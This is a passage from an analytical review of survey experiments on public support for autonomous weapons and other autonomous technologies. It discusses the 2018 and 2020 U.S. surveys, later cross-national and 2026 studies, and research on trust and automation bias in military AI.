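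A small advantage in accuracy was therefore enough to move a majority to the autonomous drone. This supports Horowitz's claim that opposition depends on context, using an outcome his own experiment had left out. It also fits his later finding with Maxey about civilian protection. But respondents who answered "neither" then had to pick one of the two drones, so the 61 percent measures preference between them, not approval of autonomous weapons. Roughly a third still preferred the human pilot when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians.

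Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka didn't test a version in which the autonomous drone was the riskier one. This version mattered less for their study than for Horowitz's, because people already seem to assume that autonomous drones are riskier. A separate group of 300 Americans put the chance of a mistaken target at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. But fear of mistakes can't fully explain the preference for piloted drones, since even people who thought the risks were about equal tended to prefer them.

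Some of the remaining opposition was moral. In another survey, about 41 percent of respondents thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a drone pilot to do it. But 71 percent saw no difference between the two drones in whether they violate human dignity, which campaigners often say killing by algorithm does. Respondents more concerned about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but only when it was no more accurate than the piloted one.

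Another common argument against autonomous weapons is that no one would be responsible for their mistakes. Most respondents agreed it would be harder to hold someone accountable, but telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference to their choice. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), Americans approved less of a strike that killed civilians when the weapon was more autonomous, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much. This suggests people may expect someone to take the blame whatever the machine does.

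In Macdonald's 2015 survey, people worried about civilians preferred a pilot in the cockpit to a drone. In the Nigerian scenario, 93 percent of those with no information about accuracy preferred a drone with a remote pilot to one with no pilot. A remote pilot can therefore worry people or reassure them, depending on the alternative. The public may want the option with more human involvement when civilians could die, but it will give that up for greater accuracy, at least in a survey.

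Danger to soldiers seems to raise support for machines when the machines would keep those soldiers safe. It did so for pilots in the 2015 survey and for troops in Horowitz's experiment. Danger to ground troops didn't make drones more popular in the 2015 survey, perhaps because replacing the pilot overhead wouldn't take those troops out of danger.

The newest experiment, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues' *Mind over Metal* (2026), tested whether these results hold outside the United States by surveying people in Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. It varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries. The type of enemy had no significant effect,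 which counters the suspicion that people accepted autonomous weapons in earlier experiments only because the targets were terrorists.

Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries, but an older poll gives reason for caution about that difference. Ipsos's 2018 poll on lethal autonomous weapons, which covered 26 countries, found 36 percent support in Brazil, 32 percent in China and 24 percent in the United States. Opposition was also higher in China (60 percent) than in the United States (52 percent). Chinese opinion may have changed since then, or the ranking may depend on whether people judge the weapons in general or a particular strike.

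## The joint surveys of 2018 and 2020

Macdonald and Horowitz wrote their two joint papers with Schneider and Kahn. In *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2022) asked whether the pandemic had made Americans keener on machines that work without people. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked who supports such machines and why. Both papers use the same two surveys, in which 1,000 American adults in autumn 2018 and a different 1,000 in autumn 2020 answered the same core questions. The papers therefore count as one body of evidence, which is old because people answered before ChatGPT existed.

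The questions covered self-driving cars, surgery by autonomous systems, automated responses to cyber attacks, and autonomous weapons. For each, respondents had to imagine that the technology had advanced far enough to work with little or no human input, then say whether they would support this. They chose from four answers, ranging from strong support to strong opposition, with no "don't know" option.

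| Use | Somewhat or very supportive, 2018 | Somewhat or very supportive, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 47.7% | 49.9% |
| Surgery | 45.3% | 38.1% |
| Cyber defence | 57.6% | 47.3% |
| Weapons | 40.7% | 31.0% |

Weapons had the least support in both years. Only cars gained support, and by so little that chance could explain it. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points, so the other three falls are probably real. (Elsewhere the pandemic paper gives 59 and 48 percent for cyber defence, without explaining the difference.)

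The level of support for autonomous weapons is less certain than its fall from 2018 to 2020. A 2018 Brookings Institution poll, which *Adopting AI* cites, found about 30 percent support for AI in warfare, and the Ipsos poll of the same year found even less support among Americans for autonomous weapons. The gap between these polls and the joint survey is at least as large as that fall. Ipsos respondents could say they weren't sure, which probably explains part of the gap.

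### Did the pandemic change opinion?

Horowitz and colleagues treat the two years as a natural experiment. They argue that the technology didn't change in any way the public would have noticed, so a shift in opinion could plausibly come from the pandemic. But they had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic, so other events in those two years, such as a presidential election or more news about AI, could also have changed people's minds.

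The pandemic gave people a reason to want fewer human drivers and surgeons near them, but the researchers thought cyber defence had little to do with the risk of infection. Support for it still fell by ten points, about as much as support for weapons, so something other than fear of infection probably contributed to the decline. Growing worry about safety doesn't seem to explain it, because concern about the safety of these technologies fell very slightly over the same period.

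The only sign of a pandemic effect concerns surgery. In 2020, respondents who had lost a friend or relative to COVID-19 averaged 2.51 on the four-point scale of support, compared with 2.35 for everyone else. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to protect health workers or themselves. But the whole 2018 sample had averaged 2.48, about the same as the bereaved respondents in 2020. Their loss may have kept their support from falling, or they may always have been more favourable. The 2018 results can't show which, because that survey questioned different people.

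### Familiarity with AI

The 2020 survey scored each person's familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. Respondents got one point for using AI at work, one for using it at home, and one for letting it choose music or films. They got another point for each correct answer to two multiple-choice questions. One of these asked which of four techniques is not an example of supervised learning.

Almost two-thirds of respondents scored 0 or 1, and only three people scored 5. The index is also rather noisy, because someone who guessed on both four-option questions had about a 44 percent chance of earning at least one point.

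People with higher familiarity scores were more supportive of autonomous cars, surgery and cyber defence, but not of weapons. *Adopting AI* reports that support rose by 9 percent for cars, 10 percent for surgery and 6 percent for cyber defence between low and high familiarity. These percentages seem to understate the difference, because they match the coefficients in the paper's tables, which give the change for a single step on the index, in points on the four-point scale. Going from 0 to 5 on the index would raise support for cars by nearly half a point.

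The researchers had expected weapons to be the exception, because most Americans may one day ride in a driverless car but know autonomous weapons only from films and the news. That may be right, but the tables suggest another explanation. People who used AI at home or at work were slightly more supportive of weapons, though that result just missed the usual threshold for significance. People who did better on the knowledge questions were less supportive, and that result was significant. The two could cancel each other out in the combined index. The researchers don't discuss this, and report only that knowledge wasn't associated with *greater* support for anything. The knowledge result is one among many and is based on two hard questions, so it would need repeating before anyone relied on it.

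It may also explain a difference between the two papers. The pandemic paper found that familiarity was associated with support for weapons in 2018 but not in 2020. The 2018 survey covered only the use of AI at home and at work, so "familiarity" that year meant only use.

The papers contradict each other on race. The pandemic paper reports that white respondents were less likely to support autonomous weapons in 2020, whereas the text of *Adopting AI* reports that non-white respondents were. The latter seems to have the direction backwards, because the regression table in the accepted manuscript of *Adopting AI* shows that white respondents scored 0.46 points lower on the four-point scale, with other traits held constant. Neither paper predicted or explains the difference, and there was none in 2018.

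Prior military service made no difference to support for weapons, much as the ground controllers' experience with drones had made no significant difference to their preferences. This is weak evidence that veterans think like everyone else, because only about 110 people in each survey had served, and the surveys could easily have missed a gap of less than about nine points.

### Delegation and ride-sharing

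Horowitz, Kahn, Macdonald and Schneider also proposed that people accept a machine more easily if they have already handed the task to another person. Someone who takes an Uber to work has given up control of the car and only has to decide whether software would drive as well as the driver, while someone who drives to work would first have to give up control.

The survey results for cars fit this idea. Among the 564 respondents who had never used ride-sharing apps before the pandemic, 42 percent supported self-driving cars, compared with 63 percent of those who had used the apps a few times a year. Support was also above 60 percent in every group that used the apps more often. Of those who had never used the apps, 32 percent were willing to ride in a self-driving car, compared with 50 percent of the occasional users.

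However, ride-sharing users may be more open to new technology in general. Their greater support for autonomous cars remained after the researchers took account of age, education, party, familiarity with AI and whether people lived in a city. But the researchers' tables show that ride-sharing users were also more supportive of autonomous weapons, by almost as much (0.15 points for each step up in frequency of use, compared with 0.19 for cars). A general openness to technology would explain both results, whereas experience of delegating driving explains only the result for cars.

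Two other tests gave the theory little support. The 123 respondents without a driving licence, who already depend on other people to drive them, averaged 2.52 in support for self-driving cars, compared with 2.37 for licence holders, but the difference could be due to chance. Autonomous surgery was no more popular than autonomous cars, although the theory predicted it would be, because patients always hand the operation over to a surgeon. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that driving is an everyday task that people can take back at any moment, whereas a patient has little choice and may be unconscious. This distinction is reasonable, but they drew it only after the prediction had failed.

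### Approving of a technology and using it

The researchers expected people to be more willing to approve of a technology for society than to use it themselves. They link this to Macdonald and Schneider's work on trust, in which trusting a machine means being willing to use it. In 2020, support for self-driving cars averaged 2.41 on the four-point scale, while willingness to ride in one averaged 2.19. For cyber defence, the averages were 2.36 and 2.23.

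*Adopting AI* reports a gap for surgery too, but it's unclear what this gap measures, because the questionnaire printed with the paper has no question about undergoing autonomous surgery. Its only other question about support is whether AI should help decide who gets scarce healthcare.

The gap reverses for weapons, where average support in 2020 was 2.03 in general but 2.31 when the question concerned a mission of high importance to national security. The researchers suggest that a severe threat might lead people to set ethical concerns aside.

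This second question doesn't really measure willingness to use the weapon, though, because respondents would neither operate it nor be anywhere near its target. They were again saying whether they approved of its use, this time with a good reason to approve. The result is therefore closer to Horowitz's 2016 finding, that support rises when the weapons seem more necessary, than to the ground controllers' choice of aircraft. A fair equivalent of riding in a driverless car would be letting the weapon fire near one's own platoon, which the researchers didn't ask about. Even for the important mission, average support stayed below the middle of the scale.

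Respondents also worried more about what autonomous weapons would do to civilians than about the safety of any other technology in the survey. Their average answer in 2020 fell between "very" and "extremely" concerned.

### What newer surveys show

In January 2026, as part of their nine-country survey, Jungherr and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 in the middle, analysing satellite images averaged 5.22 and identifying possible targets for air strikes averaged 4.85. A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention averaged 4.31.

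Americans therefore rated an autonomous weapon slightly above the middle of the scale in 2026, after rating such weapons below it in 2020. This doesn't show that support has grown, because the newer question described a defensive system and asked whether it was appropriate. People could also decline to judge, and 22 percent of the Americans gave the defence system no rating. Across the nine countries, people who rated none of the six uses tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy on principle, so the averages probably slightly overstate public acceptance.

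The same Americans agreed strongly (6.05 out of 7) that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Some who endorsed that principle apparently still found the autonomous defence system acceptable. They may not have thought the principle applied to firing at enemy units on a battlefield, or they may hold it less firmly than they say.

People who saw more risk in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use, which Jungherr and colleagues hadn't expected. They suggest that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may want their own country to have it before its rivals do, or that people who have thought more about AI may see both more benefits and more dangers in it. In support of the first explanation, they cite *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), which surveyed 2,500 Americans to study whether outside threats lead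 people to support autonomous weapons.

Zwald and colleagues study questions closer to Macdonald's own about trust. In three experiments with a representative sample of Americans, they varied how much control a human or a machine had over a battlefield system. The degree of autonomy had little effect on whether people thought the system was reliable. But as autonomy increased, people had less of the kind of trust they would place in a person, and they blamed the operator less when a mistake killed civilians.

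Reliability is close to what Macdonald calls confidence, so people seem able to have confidence in a machine while missing the person who used to be in charge of it. Some of the ground controllers who wanted a pilot with "skin in the game" may have felt the same way. The experiments' findings on blame conflict with the 2022 study by the Prague researchers, in which Americans blamed operators just as much when the weapon was more autonomous.

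### The risk of too much trust

People can trust a machine too much as well as too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of too little trust. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite problem. In 2003, the Patriot missile system's errors in automatically identifying aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

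Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft identification task that West Point cadets later completed. In both versions, the advice came from an AI or a human analyst and was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would avoid its advice, that those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and that those who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. They measured people's background in AI with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, similar to the one in the joint surveys but scored from 0 to 1. In their model, people at the bottom of the index have a predicted 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those at the top.

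The drop at the highest scores is less certain than it looks, because the 16 percent applies to a perfect score of 1 and nobody scored much above 0.9. For the highest scores people achieved, the paper's coefficients imply about 19 percent, almost the same as for people who knew nothing. These figures measure how much people relied on the AI, and a person who relies on it more may do better or worse. Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the AI's advice was often right.

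People also followed a human adviser slightly more often than an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but they followed the AI more often when the adviser was described as still being tested and trained. Horowitz and Kahn think people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an inexperienced human. That preference would be dangerous in an army that fields software early.

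People with military training may be more cautious about AI. Among the West Point cadets, those who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points. In the comparison group of young people from the general public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points. The cadets knew more about AI and were more excited about it, so their caution doesn't seem to come from a general dislike of the technology.

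Some soldiers may trust AI too little. In *AI for Military Support*, Schneier (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. They tended to resist its recommendations, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. They resisted less and weighed the advice more thoughtfully when it came with an explanation.
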